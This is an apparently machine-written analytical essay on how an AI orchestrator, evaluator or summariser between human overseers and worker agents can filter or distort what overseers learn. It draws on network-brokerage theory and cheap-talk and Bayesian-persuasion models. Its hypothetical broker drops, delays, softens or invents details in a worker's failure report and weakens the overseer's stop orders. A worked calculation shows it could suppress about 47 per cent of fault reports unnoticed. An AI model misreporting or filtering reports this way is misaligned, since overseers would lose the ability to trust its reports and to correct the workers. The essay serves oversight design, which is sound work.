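# Risks of an AI Broker Between Human Overseers and Other AI Systems

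## An AI system between overseers and other AI systems

People who supervise many AI systems at once often do so through another AI system. This intermediary assigns the work, grades it or summarizes the records, and the supervisors read what it passes on. If they have little or no other contact with the systems doing the work, what they know about those systems depends on the intermediary.

An overseer is a person or team responsible for checking AI systems and able to correct or stop them. A worker agent is an AI system that does part of a task and whose conduct the overseer wants to know about. An intermediary is any party that passes information between two others. A broker is an intermediary between parties who have little or no direct contact, such as an estate agent who keeps buyer and seller apart.

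### Agents and delegation

Most of these AI systems run on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to follow instructions and write. On its own, the model gives an answer and stops. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains that the software around the model turns it into an agent by letting it work in a loop. The model plans a step, uses its tools to carry it out (running code, searching the web, filling in a form), observes the result, and repeats the process.

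One of those tools can start another agent. In an example OpenAI gives developers, the main agent starts two subagents and gives each one of two sets of release notes, which list the changes in a new version of a program. It asks each subagent for the changes that customers will notice and the steps they must take, then combines the answers into a single summary, which is what the user reads.

In Claude Code, a coding tool from Anthropic, a subagent ordinarily starts with no view of the user's conversation. The main agent writes it a task message, and the subagent works separately and returns only a summary. Subagents can start other subagents, by default down to three layers below the main conversation, and up to 20 can run at once. They are meant to keep detail out of the main conversation, and Anthropic recommends them for side tasks that would otherwise flood it with logs and search results.

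Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that coding tools started teams of workers in this way, but that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents across different parts of the business.

### Why overseers do not read everything

Suppose that 20 agents each write a page a minute. In an eight-hour day they produce 9,600 pages, and 40 people reading at two minutes a page would need the whole next day to read them. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for the general problem, in which agents act faster than people can review and the load grows with the number of agents. Reviewers under that load get tired and approve by reflex, or come to trust the automated output and stop forming their own view.

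More reviewers would solve only part of this problem. When several agents share a task, the reasons for a decision are scattered across their logs and the messages between them, so a person may understand each entry and still not know what the system as a whole did. Each agent's unsummarised log is also hard to read. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes such logs as long, unstructured and difficult to compare from one run to the next. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that tracing a failure to the responsible agent by hand becomes impractical as the logs get longer. Even a short investigation of one incident at OpenAI, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), took three specialists a total of six days on site.

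### How an AI system comes to stand in between

An AI system between overseers and other AI systems is often an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among worker agents and combines their results. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes one for a mine's operations centre. A dispatcher types a question in ordinary language. The orchestrator, the centre's "single point of contact", splits the question, calls one agent for equipment effectiveness and another for performance, handles any errors, and writes one answer. It does no analysis of its own. Each answer cites the trace of calls behind it, so a dispatcher who doubts a figure can at least see which agents the orchestrator called.

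Organisations also put AI in the middle as an evaluator. Reid and colleagues explain that fixed rules handle free text poorly, so another language model often does the judging that a person would otherwise do. At an insurer, for example, one agent might sort incoming claims and another assess them. A judge model then reads every assessment and flags the implausible ones. A claims manager reads the flagged assessments and knows only that the others passed.

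AI can also summarise or analyse the records once the work is over. A developer whose team of agents has failed at a task can open the tool in *DiLLS* (2026), which arranges the log in layers. The top layer summarises the plans the agents tried and how those plans fared, and the bottom layer is the complete log of each operation. The five developers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed wanted this sort of overview first, but they also insisted on access to the original logs.

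An orchestrator passes messages in both directions between the overseers and the other AI systems during the work. Evaluators and summarisers mostly pass messages to the overseers. A single system may well do all three jobs.

### One overseer, one broker, four workers

The simplest network with a broker has one overseer, H, one broker, B, and four worker agents, W1 to W4. Every message passes through B, including messages between workers.

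```
               H
               |
               B
         /   |   |   \
       W1   W2   W3   W4
```

Sociologists call the missing connections structural holes. They measure a position like B's by its betweenness, which is how often a party lies on the shortest paths between others.

Suppose a company is moving its customer records to a new database, and H must decide by 6 p.m. whether to switch over that night. Each worker must copy 12,000 records. W1, W2 and W4 have no trouble. W3 reports to B that 340 records failed to copy, that it skipped the integrity check on the rest because the check kept timing out, and that the switch should wait.

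B can withhold this report, so that H hears only that the copying is over. H cannot tell a worker with nothing to report from one whose report B has dropped. B can also delay the report until seven, when the switch is already under way. A broker that withholds or delays some of what it receives is filtering, and it can do a good deal of this without passing on a false statement.

Distortion is passing on content that differs in meaning from what came in, whether by intent or by error. B can reword W3's report as "a few records need a retry", which understates the 340 failures and leaves out the skipped check. It can merge the report with the other three and write that 99.3 per cent of 48,000 records copied successfully. That figure is correct, but it replaces W3's failure rate of nearly 3 per cent with an overall rate of 0.7 per cent, and the merged report omits the advice to wait. B can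 also invent details, such as that W3 has since run the check and found no errors. It may do so without meaning to deceive, since a language model may fill a gap with whatever usually goes there. OpenAI evidently has this in mind, because the main agent's instructions in the release-notes example end with "Do not invent missing details."

How much this matters depends on the intermediary's leverage, meaning how far it can change what the overseer believes or does by choosing what to pass on. If H would have switched over that night whatever B reported, B had no leverage over the decision. If W3's own words would have made H wait, B in effect made the decision. B has less leverage if H can count the records in the new database without asking anybody.

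Now suppose the report arrives intact, and H replies with orders to stop copying, leave the old database alone, and find out why the check timed out. B has to turn this reply into messages for four workers. It can send the order only to W3, delay it until the current batch is done, or weaken "stop" to "pause when convenient". It can also add an instruction of its own, or falsely say that H has approved deleting the old records.

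The workers would have trouble noticing this. Reid and colleagues point out that agents tend to assume a request from above is properly authorized. In Claude Code, the main agent writes a subagent's task from the user's message, even when the user names the subagent, and Anthropic doesn't give subagents the tool for asking the user questions. Permission prompts are an exception, because Claude Code shows them to the user and doesn't accept another agent's message as approval. The network of H, B and the workers has no such exception, so when H asks whether the copying has stopped, both the question and the answer pass through B.

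Actual products are rarely this closed. Claude Code keeps each subagent's full transcript in a separate file, for 30 days by default. OpenAI's live event stream is not a complete transcript, but a developer can look up every subagent's saved history. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a more open, experimental mode in which a lead agent assigns tasks and combines results, but the user can open any teammate's transcript and write to that teammate directly. This makes the lead an intermediary but not a broker. The network of H, B and four workers is a limiting case, and a real arrangement comes closer to it whenever people have other routes to the workers but no time to use them.

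### Why a report misleads

Go back to "a few records need a retry". B could have come to write that in quite different ways.

B may simply have lost detail in condensing four long reports into one short one. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent a request that is accurate but omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent makes its usual assumption that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport, even though nothing in the chain favoured that outcome. If losing detail is B's only fault, it will omit good news about as often as bad.

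Even an unintended bias can push B's errors in one direction. Developers train language models to be agreeable to their users, and if B has that habit, it could repeatedly soften bad news without aiming to mislead anyone. If B and the workers run on the same underlying model, they may also share blind spots, and B may see nothing odd in W3's decision to skip a check. H gains little by reading more of B's reports, because the errors all lean the same way.

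In deliberate misreporting, B has the correct account but passes on a different one to serve some aim, such as finishing the migration on time. Reid and colleagues say that an agent "plans" when it produces output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it, without claiming that the agent has human-like intent. "Deliberate" can be read the same way. A year earlier, in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) judged that most of the risk to organisations at that time came from unreliable models, not strategic deception. They advised organisations to keep watching the research on deception as models became more capable.

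H cannot tell from one sentence which of these causes produced it, but someone with the raw record and a long series of B's reports might. Errors from lost detail should follow no consistent direction, while errors from an unintended bias should lean the same way whatever is at stake. If B is misreporting deliberately, its reports will probably change when the stakes change or when somebody is likely to check. The line between bias and intent is not sharp, though. If B's training rewarded reports that pleased their readers, its behaviour could look like either.

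B's position matters in all of these cases because carelessness or dishonesty in B can affect everything H hears and everything the workers hear from H. The same fault in W3 can mislead H about only a quarter of the copying. Reid and colleagues (2025) observed that an orchestrator's limitations can become bottlenecks for the whole system, and that the agents below it generally cannot see the full task. Those agents are therefore unlikely to catch its mistakes. Nor can anyone watch an orchestrator reach its decisions. According to *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, finding out whether a failure began in the orchestrator, in a worker or in the handoff between them requires reconstructing the full reasoning trace afterwards.

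### Two questions and the evidence for them

Under what conditions could an intermediary filter or distort what overseers see enough to change what they do? Which ways of connecting overseers, intermediaries and worker AIs reduce the intermediary's influence?

Much of the relevant work is about people and predates AI agents. Sociologists have tried to explain why a position between others confers an advantage. Economists model how an intermediary with its own aims chooses how much to reveal. The conditions they derive are exact but depend on the models' assumptions. Laboratory experimenters can randomly assign people to central or outlying positions, which separates the effect of a position from the character of the people who tend to occupy it, but the stakes are small. Field researchers can follow brokers who have careers and money at risk, but they cannot choose who becomes one.

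Experiments with AI agents provide direct evidence about whether AI systems behave like people in the same position. A researcher who has W3's original report can compare it line by line with what B passed on, or change which agents can communicate with each other and run the same task again. Evidence about behavior outside tests comes only from observing AI intermediaries in use, where nobody controls the conditions and a distortion is recorded only if somebody notices it.

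## Why position in a network gives power

*Network Brokerage* (Kwon et al., 2020) credits the German sociologist Georg Simmel with the core intuition behind research on brokers, though he never used the word "brokerage". In *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (1902), Simmel asked how a third member changes the relationship between two others. The third may mediate between them and want nothing in return, or may profit from their being apart. Simmel called a third who profits in this way the *tertius gaudens*, Latin for "the third who rejoices".

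A small party whose votes decide between two large ones is in this position. Simmel thought that some difference or distance between the other two was enough, even if they were not enemies. After the Norman conquest, the English king ruled two peoples whose legal customs did not fit together, so they could not unite behind a common law that would bind the crown. Royal power declined as the two peoples merged.

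The *tertius gaudens* finds other people already divided. Simmel treated *divide et impera* (divide and rule) as a variation in which the third party causes the division or works to keep it. For example, the government of Venice offered large rewards for denouncing suspicious characters. Nobody could be sure that a close acquaintance was not an informer, so plots that needed many people to trust each other never got started.

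Simmel also noticed that an honest mediator filters, passing on the substance of each side's demands and holding back whatever would needlessly inflame the other. He wrote that testimonials passed through several hands often fail to persuade because the feeling behind them is lost. In the example of the customer records, B could pass on all of W3's figures and the advice to wait, but in the same even tone as three routine reports, and H might miss that W3's report was urgent.

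The third party loses its advantage when the other two unite, and can also lose it when some outside fact settles the matter. In England, Simmel wrote, shipbuilders and carpenters fought over which trade should do certain jobs, and an employer could threaten to replace either with the other. One proposal was to fix a wage for each kind of work, whichever trade did it. The employer would still choose between the trades but could no longer use the choice to push wages down. H's own count of the records in the new database would have a similar effect, because B cannot influence the result.

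### Hearing more, and deciding what others hear

The American sociologist Ronald Burt turned this into a theory of networks. In *Structural Holes* (1992), he argued that people who bridge gaps between others gain two benefits, information and control. His later chapter *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital* illustrates these benefits with two imaginary managers, James and Robert, who have the same number of contacts. James's contacts all lead back into one group. Robert belongs to that group too, but also has a strong tie to someone in each of two other groups.

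Robert has an information advantage because he hears more, hears it earlier and gets fewer repeats. People in all three groups are also more likely to think of him when an opportunity comes up. He has a control advantage because the groups have to go through him. This gives him a disproportionate say in whose interests prevail when the groups meet, and he can present himself differently to each, a tactic historians have studied in the Medici of Florence. Burt wrote that the *tertius* moves "accurate, ambiguous, or distorted information" between contacts as strategy requires.

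The two advantages affect an overseer very differently. The company put B there to hear from four workers before H does, and this does H no harm. Control also requires that H and the workers lack a direct connection. If an AI system read every log while H and the workers talked freely, it would still hear first and hear most, but H could ask W3 what happened, so a misleading summary would not deceive H for long.

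People on either side of what Burt calls a structural hole may know about each other, but they are busy with their own affairs and pay the other side little attention. So a hole remains if H could open a transcript but never does.

Burt contrasted this argument with that of the sociologist James Coleman, who held that the valuable networks are closed ones, where everybody is connected and people notice how each member behaves. On Coleman's view, the James in Burt's example is better placed, because his contacts know each other and can act together against anyone who cheats. In the network of H, B and four workers, nobody can do this to B. If B tells W1 that H wants speed and tells W2 that H wants care, the two workers cannot compare their instructions. Burt himself argued that brokerage creates value and that closure helps a group obtain that value.

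A broker does not have to exploit its position. In *Social Networks, the Tertius Iungens Orientation, and Involvement in Innovation* (2005), David Obstfeld described the opposite habit, the *tertius iungens* or "third who joins". Such a broker introduces people who do not know each other, or helps those who already do work together. In one engineering division of a car manufacturer, people with this orientation were more involved in innovation. An orchestrator would act this way if it opened a direct line between W3 and H instead of rewriting W3's report.

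Obstfeld, Borgatti and Davis (2014), in *Brokerage as a process*, distinguish the structure, in which a third party connects two others who have no tie, from the third party's behavior. They describe three orientations: a conduit, who passes things along, the *gaudens* and the *iungens*. The same person may switch between them. Quintane and Carnabuci (2016), in *How Do Brokers Broker?*, argue that people who bridge gaps tend to keep control of the flow of information when dealing with colleagues outside their long-term relationships. A map of who can talk to whom shows where B could filter information, but not whether B will do so.

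### Counting the paths through a broker

Linton Freeman supplied betweenness, the standard measure of such a position. *Centrality in Social Networks* (Freeman, 1979) reviewed earlier work and found three rival ideas of what makes somebody central: having many direct contacts, being close to everyone, and lying between others. The last two both bear on control, because closeness makes a person less dependent on go-betweens and betweenness lets a person act as one. Earlier researchers had pointed out that a person on the path between two others can influence the group by withholding or distorting what passes, and Freeman described betweenness as an index of the potential to do this.

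Take any two parties *i* and *j*. Let *g(i,j)* be the number of shortest paths between them, and *g(i,j | k)* the number of those that pass through a third party *k*. The betweenness of *k* adds up the fraction over every pair:

```
betweenness of k  =  sum over all pairs i, j of   g(i,j | k) / g(i,j)
```

A pair of parties adds 1 if *k* lies on the only shortest path between them, and one half if *k* lies on one of two shortest paths.

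In the example network, B is connected to five other parties. These five form 10 pairs, and the only shortest path between each pair runs through B, so B's betweenness is 10. H and the workers each score 0. Freeman proved that the centre of a star has the highest possible betweenness, (n² − 3n + 2)/2 for *n* parties, which is 10 for six parties.

If H gains a direct line to W1, that pair can communicate without B, and B's betweenness falls from 10 to 9. This change is small for the network as a whole but larger for H. Six of the original 10 pairs joined one worker to another, and H does not learn about the workers through those paths. B controlled all four pairs that joined H to a worker and now controls three, a drop of a quarter.

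Freeman had a separate measure for this. Freeman (1980), in *The Gatekeeper, Pair-Dependency and Structural Centrality*, defined the dependency of one party on another by adding up the same fractions for one party's paths only:

```
dependency of i on k  =  sum over all j of   g(i,j | k) / g(i,j)
```

The new line reduces H's dependency on B from 4 to 3. Freeman gives the example of a chain of seven people, lettered *a* to *g*. The person in the middle, *d*, has nearly twice the betweenness of *b*. But *a*, at the end of the chain, needs *b* to reach all five of the others, so *a* depends more on *b* than on *d*. An overall score would hide this. Freeman also repeats an example from the psychologist Alex Bavelas, of a work group that spoke Italian, a boss who spoke only English, and one bilingual worker. She had no rank, but all communication between the boss and the group went through her.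 Freeman concluded that when somebody in authority can reach many others only through such a person, "the high status person virtually abdicates his or her advantage."

Burt's measure, constraint, captures how far a party's connections lead back to a single contact. Let *p(i,j)* be the share of *i*'s ties that go to *j*, and let *q* stand for each of *i*'s other contacts:

```
constraint on i  =  sum over contacts j of   ( p(i,j) + sum over q of p(i,q) × p(q,j) )²
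```

The product inside the brackets is the part of *i*'s network that leads to *j* indirectly, through other contacts. B has five contacts with no ties to each other, so each contributes (1/5)², and the constraint on B is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. H has one contact, who takes up the whole of H's network, and the constraint on H is 1² = 1.0. (Burt multiplies these scores by 100.)

The table applies the measures to the original network and to three ways of adding lines to it.

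| Network | B's betweenness | H's dependency on B | Constraint on B | Constraint on H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything goes through B | 10 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| H also has a line to W1 | 9 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| The workers all have lines to each other | 4 | 4 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| H has a line to every worker | 3 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Connecting the workers to each other cuts B's betweenness by more than half but doesn't change H's position. The workers can now compare the instructions B gave them, which Coleman would have approved of, but they still have to report any discrepancy through B. An organisation that measured safety by B's betweenness would therefore overestimate its progress.

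H's dependency also has limits as a measure. It treats all four workers alike, but a line to W1, who had no trouble copying records, would not have brought H the news from W3. It also ignores longer paths. Suppose H has the line to W1, W1 can talk to W2, and W2 can talk to W3. H could then reach W3 in three steps without B, but the shortest path takes two steps and runs through B, so the formula still treats B as having full control over contact between H and W3.

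A broker's power also depends on which way messages travel. Freeman's formulas assume that every link carries messages both ways, which is true of an orchestrator but not of most evaluators and summarisers. *Betweenness centrality measures for directed graphs* (White and Borgatti, 1994) extends the formulas to one-way links by counting the path from *i* to *j* separately from the path back. As an orchestrator, B lies on 20 one-way paths, of which four carry reports up to H and four carry orders down. If B only summarises, the workers send to B and B sends to H, so B lies on only four paths, all leading up to H. A summariser therefore has as much control as an orchestrator over what H learns, but none over how H's orders reach the workers.

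### Whose side the broker is on

Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez (1989), in *Structures of Mediation*, sorted brokers by the groups that the parties belong to. The broker is the second of three parties, receiving something from the first and passing it to the third, when the first has no direct tie to the third. There are five types of broker, depending on which of the three parties share a group.

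| Role | Who shares a group | Example with AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinator | All three | An orchestrator gives one worker agent's result to another |
| Itinerant broker | Sender and receiver only | An AI assistant passes one colleague's message to another |
| Gatekeeper | Broker and receiver only | An orchestrator turns a person's order into tasks for worker agents |
| Representative | Sender and broker only | An orchestrator reports the workers' results to a person |
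| Liaison | Nobody | An auditing firm's AI reports on a company's agents to a regulator |

In the first four examples, people are one group and AI systems are the other. With this grouping, an orchestrator fills three of the roles in a single job. It is a representative when it reports to people, a gatekeeper when it passes their orders down, and a coordinator among the workers. Evaluators and summarisers are representatives because they are AI systems that report to people on other AI systems.

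The insurer that installs a judge model to check claims assessments would probably object to that label, because it chose the judge to look after the claims manager's interests. If we group the judge by whom it is supposed to serve, it belongs with the manager and becomes a gatekeeper that decides which assessments the manager sees.

Gould and Fernandez's scheme takes the groups as given, so it cannot be used to decide which grouping is right. For oversight, the useful grouping is the one that predicts the broker's errors. A judge that shares the blind spots of the agents it judges behaves like one of them, even if it has instructions to serve the manager.

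### Conclusions without the evidence

None of this explains why H would accept B's account. James March and Herbert Simon's *Organizations* (1958) offers an explanation that does not depend on cunning. It uses the term "uncertainty absorption" for when someone draws conclusions from evidence and passes on only the conclusions. Organisations do this routinely. For example, a sales office sends headquarters a forecast, and headquarters plans production around it without seeing the calls and guesses behind it.

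If B reads W3's log and concludes that the copying is essentially complete, H receives only that conclusion. The message leaves out the doubt that was plain in the log, and H has no way to recover it.

March and Simon pointed out that H can do little in this situation except look for contradictions within the report or between it and other reports. Otherwise H has to take the report more or less as it stands, and can interpret it only by knowing how far to trust the source and which way the source tends to lean. March and Simon thought that people who absorb uncertainty gain influence because others adopt their conclusions as facts and base decisions on them. Some people use this deliberately to gain power, but many do so without noticing.

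The effect accumulates across layers. If a worker agent has subagents, the worker draws a conclusion from their conclusions, B draws another from the worker's, and H reads a conclusion three inferences away from any record. Burt makes the related point, citing research on a securities exchange, that information gets worse as it passes along a chain of intermediaries.

Uncertainty absorption makes even an honest B less reassuring. H uses an intermediary because H has no time to review the evidence, so even a competent and well-meaning one passes on conclusions instead. H then cannot tell a good conclusion from a bad one.

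### Whether a broker can keep the position

Burt and Freeman mostly treated the network as fixed. But if a position between others is valuable, other people should want to occupy it, and those who lose from it should want to bypass it. Economists and sociologists have modelled what happens when people act on these incentives, and two well-known papers reach opposite conclusions.

Sanjeev Goyal and Fernando Vega-Redondo (2007), in *Structural Holes in Social Networks*, assume that every pair of people who can reach each other produces one unit of value. Two people with a direct link split it in half. Without a direct link, they split it equally with any intermediary who lies on every route between them, however long, and other intermediaries get nothing. Each link has a cost for both people who maintain it.

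In a star of six people, the broker in the centre earns half a unit from each of five direct links and a third of a unit from each of the 10 pairs the broker connects, or about 5.8 units before the cost of links. Each of the others earns half a unit from the link with the broker and a third from each of the other four people, or about 1.8 units. If two of them set up a direct link, each one's share rises from a third to a half, a gain of only one sixth of a unit. When a link costs more than that, they do better to keep dealing through the broker.

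In a ring, by contrast, everyone has two routes to everyone else, so nobody is an unavoidable intermediary who can collect a fee. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, any two people can rearrange their links together. Two members of a large ring can profit by doing so, because they can become unavoidable intermediaries for many of the others. Goyal and Vega-Redondo use similar arguments to show that, in large groups and over a range of link costs, competition to be an intermediary leads to a star around one broker.

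*Dynamics of Networks if Everyone Strives for Structural Holes* (Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt, 2008) examines Burt's own suspicion that the advantage would not last. In its model, people try to minimize their constraint. Any two people can add a link if both agree, either can drop it alone, and there is no separate penalty for having links.

The example network would soon change under these rules. If H and W1 link to each other, the constraint on each falls from 1.00 to 0.92, while the constraint on B rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and B cannot stop them. Every other outlying pair has the same incentive. Buskens and van de Rijt find that most stable networks consist of two groups of about equal size, in which each person is tied to everyone in the other group and nobody in their own. With three people in each group, everyone has a constraint of 0.33 and a betweenness of 1, so all six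 are equally minor brokers.

Much of this disagreement comes from the cost of links. If links cost less than one sixth of a unit in Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, any two people at the edge of the star gain by connecting directly, so the star is unstable there too. The models also differ in what people want. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's, a person at the edge pays for one link and reaches everybody, which is good value even after the broker takes a share. In Buskens and van de Rijt's, having only one contact gives the worst score, so people at the edge will accept almost any second contact.

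Neither model includes messages that could be false. The broker takes a share or has a low constraint, and whatever passes between the others arrives unaltered. The two papers show who becomes the broker under given rules, but they don't address whether the broker tells the truth.

### What changes when the broker is software

The rules for AI systems differ, starting with who may create a link. In both models, people connect whenever it suits them. Worker agents can usually connect only where a developer has allowed it, so W3 cannot write to H without a tool for doing so. A star of AI agents is therefore evidence only that somebody designed it that way. It did not have to win any competition to form, and it will not dissolve because it serves the workers badly.

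H, or H's employer, can ask for more links. Connecting H to a worker's log may take a developer an afternoon, but H then has to spend time reading the log every day. If that time is counted, a direct link can take little work to build and still not be worth H's while. B then stays in the middle for much the same reason as Goyal and Vega-Redondo's broker does.

A human broker's position also rests on relationships that took years to form and that a successor cannot simply take over. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of research on networks of people and AI systems, points out that people can clone, reset and rewire AI agents far faster than human ties form. A company that distrusts B can therefore replace it within a day. That ought to make B's hold on the position very weak, but only if the company has a reason for distrust, which would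 have to come from a source other than B.

Copying B reduces its power as an intermediary but may leave H no better informed. If the company installs an identical second broker with lines to H and all four workers, H has two equally short paths to each worker, and H's dependency on the original B falls from 4 to 2. Under Goyal and Vega-Redondo's rules, neither broker could charge for passing messages between H and the workers, because neither is unavoidable. But if both copies tend to leave out skipped checks, H is unlikely to hear about them from either. In the formulas, any second broker counts as a real alternative, even an identical one. Hemmatian and colleagues warn of a similar problem in groups of AI agents, where a few near-duplicates can multiply across a network and destroy its diversity unnoticed.

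Only some parts of the theory assume that the broker has a motive. Simmel's *tertius gaudens* and Burt's entrepreneur both seek a private benefit, so their predictions should not be applied to B without evidence that B seeks something comparable. Freeman's measures assume no motive, because they describe what the position makes possible, and March and Simon's account assumes none either. Even without a motive, B can turn W3's doubts into a confident sentence, which misleads H just as much.

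Hemmatian and colleagues predict effects of this kind, which don't depend on the broker having a motive. They expect an AI that bridges separate groups of people to spread information faster but also distort it, and to make the groups more alike, because it compresses and translates whatever it carries. They label this a conjecture. Their broker stands between people and other people (an itinerant broker in Gould and Fernandez's terms, if the parties are grouped by kind), so applying the prediction to B, which stands between people and other AI systems, requires a further inference.

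Other parts of the review are closer to B's case. Hemmatian and colleagues treat each link as a noisy channel with limited capacity, and they suggest that the link between people and AI is usually the narrowest and noisiest in the network. The worker agents can exchange far more than H can read. On this view, somebody has to compress information at the boundary, and faster or cleverer workers only increase the amount that B must leave out. Hemmatian and colleagues argue that repetition and cross-checking at this boundary are often what keep the group accurate, even though engineers usually want to prune repeated messages as waste.

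They also describe an "escalation funnel", in which an AI handles the routine volume and sends the hard cases to people, as the insurer's judge model does. If the AI uses its own confidence to choose which cases to send, it will choose wrongly when that confidence is misplaced, and the people at the top will have no sign that anything is missing. This too is a conjecture, as is the claim that when one person directs many AI agents, checking piles up at that person and more errors get through as the number of agents and layers grows.

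Hemmatian and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence on mixed groups comes from small, short studies, and they offer their recommendations as hypotheses to test before anyone relies on them. They propose experiments that put a person and then an AI system in the same position in the same network. Comparing the two would show how much of a broker's influence comes from the position and how much from the broker.

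## Economic models of an intermediary with its own aims

Economists who model intermediaries start with what a broker would gain by filtering or distorting information. In their models, every party ranks the possible outcomes and sends the messages that lead to the ones it prefers. An aim here is only a ranking of outcomes, so economists can apply the same models to software.

### Messages that nobody can check

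In the standard model, from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), one party knows a fact and sends a message to another, who has to act on it. Sending a message does not itself lower the sender's payoff, and the receiver cannot verify it, so economists call this cheap talk.

Suppose first that W3 talks to H directly, without B. The right delay before the switch is between 0 and 10 hours, with every value equally likely, and only W3 knows it. H wants exactly the right delay, but W3 is more cautious and wants one hour more. If H took W3's figures at face value, W3 would add an hour to each. H would learn to subtract the hour, W3 would then have to add two, and so on, so H can't rely on any exact figure.

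A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose W3 says only whether the right delay is under or over three hours, and H responds with the middle of the reported range, 1.5 or 6.5 hours. When the right delay is exactly three hours, W3 would like four, which is halfway between H's two responses. W3 prefers the shorter response when the right delay is under three hours and the longer one when it is over, so it has no reason to lie. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no party can do better by changing only its own behavior.

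Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out the general rule. Put the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and let the bias *b* be the gap between what the two parties want. Each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it, so the sender can use *j* different messages only if

```
b  <  1 / ( 2 × j × (j − 1) )
```

In the example, *b* is 0.1, which allows two messages. With a gap of less than 50 minutes, W3 could use three messages, and with a gap of 2.5 hours or more, H learns nothing. H's average squared error on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.0833 with no information and 0.0308 with two messages.

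There is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which H ignores W3, so W3 has no reason to say anything meaningful. Economists usually assume that the parties settle on the most informative equilibrium because both do better in it, but the model doesn't guarantee this.

### A biased broker in the chain

*Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) models a sender whose message reaches the receiver through a chain of intermediaries, each with its own preferences about what the receiver does. In pure equilibria, where nobody randomises, intermediaries cannot improve on direct talk, greater bias can only reduce the information that reaches the receiver, and the order of the intermediaries makes no difference.

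Suppose that B cares about finishing on time and wants a shorter delay than H does. W3 reports "over three hours", which means 6.5 hours on average. If B wants two hours less than H, it would like 4.5 hours. That is closer to 6.5 than to 1.5, the average for "under three hours", so B passes the message on unchanged. If B wants three hours less, it would like 3.5 hours and does better by reporting "under three hours". H knows this and learns nothing from either message. Because the report is coarse, B can only lie by a large amount, which a mildly biased B would not want to do. B's bias therefore does not harm H as long as the gap between what they want is at most 2.5 hours.

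None of these results holds in mixed equilibria, in which an intermediary sometimes randomises. *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011) gives formulas that we can use to construct a case where a biased B helps. Suppose W3 wants a delay three hours longer than H does, so that one round of direct talk would convey nothing, and B wants a delay one hour shorter than H does. W3 says whether the right delay is under or over two hours. B always passes on "under", but changes "over" to "under" three times in eight. H responds to "under" with four hours and to "over" with six, which are the average right delays for each message given what B does.

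If B passed on every message faithfully, W3 would get a one-hour delay for saying "under", and would usually say "over" whatever the truth. Because B mixes some longer cases in with the short ones, W3 gets four hours for saying "under" and is willing to say it when it is true. H's average squared error falls from 0.0833 to 0.0733, so H is better informed than if it had listened to W3 directly, even though B distorts some of the messages.

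Ambrus and colleagues point out that much the same outcome arises if B never randomises and the others are slightly unsure how strong its bias is. The result therefore doesn't depend on B lying at random in exactly three cases out of eight, which may seem far-fetched. But H benefits only because W3 and B are biased in opposite directions by suitable amounts, which an overseer could hardly count on.

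### Suppressing true reports

B can also mislead H by dropping reports. Suppose faults occur in 10 per cent of tasks. The workers report every fault to B and never raise a false alarm. B either forwards a report unchanged or drops it. H stops a task if the chance of a fault exceeds 5 per cent, and B wants work to continue.

Take 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are faulty. If B drops *x* of the 100 reports, H hears nothing about 900 + *x* tasks, and *x* of those are faulty. By Bayes' rule:

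```
chance of a fault, given silence  =  x / (900 + x)
```

This reaches 5 per cent when *x* is about 47.4, so B can suppress about 47 per cent of fault reports and H will still let the work go on when it hears nothing. If H stops only above 10 per cent, B can suppress all of them, because silence then leaves H's estimate at the original 10 per cent.

The 47 per cent figure understates H's loss. A threshold of 5 per cent makes sense if letting a fault through is 20 times as bad as stopping a task, so each stopped task counts as a loss of 1 and each missed fault as a loss of 20. With an honest B, H stops the 100 faulty tasks and loses 100. With B filtering, H stops about 53 tasks and lets about 47 faults through, for a total loss of 1,000. H would lose the same by ignoring B and stopping every task, so B's reports are worth nothing to H even though all of them are true.

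B can also suppress a larger share of fault reports when the workers are better. If faults occur in 6 per cent of tasks and H keeps the same threshold, B can suppress 82 per cent of the reports. If faults occur in 5 per cent of tasks or fewer, B can suppress all of them.

The calculation assumes that H knows B's policy and that B keeps to it. If H wrongly thought that B forwards everything, H would take silence to mean no fault, and B could drop every report. If B could not commit to its policy, it would be tempted to drop the other 53 reports as well. H would expect this, treat silence as carrying a 10 per cent risk of a fault, and stop everything, which is the outcome B least wants. B therefore gains from a known policy that it cannot abandon. Economists call this setting Bayesian persuasion. A human go-between might struggle to keep to such a policy, but Corrao and Dai (2026) note in *The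 Bounds of Mediated Communication* that an automated algorithm can provide the commitment.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2022) extends persuasion to a chain of mediators between a sender and a receiver. The sender chooses a reporting policy, the first mediator sees it and chooses its own, and so on down to the receiver, who knows every policy. Mediators can blur or withhold what they receive but cannot add to it. A single mediator never benefits the sender. The sender does best by sending only reports that the mediator has no reason to blur and can pass on in full.

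In the fault example, no plan available to W3 would help H, because however W3 words its reports, B can mix alarming ones with reassuring ones until the all-clear stands at exactly 5 per cent.

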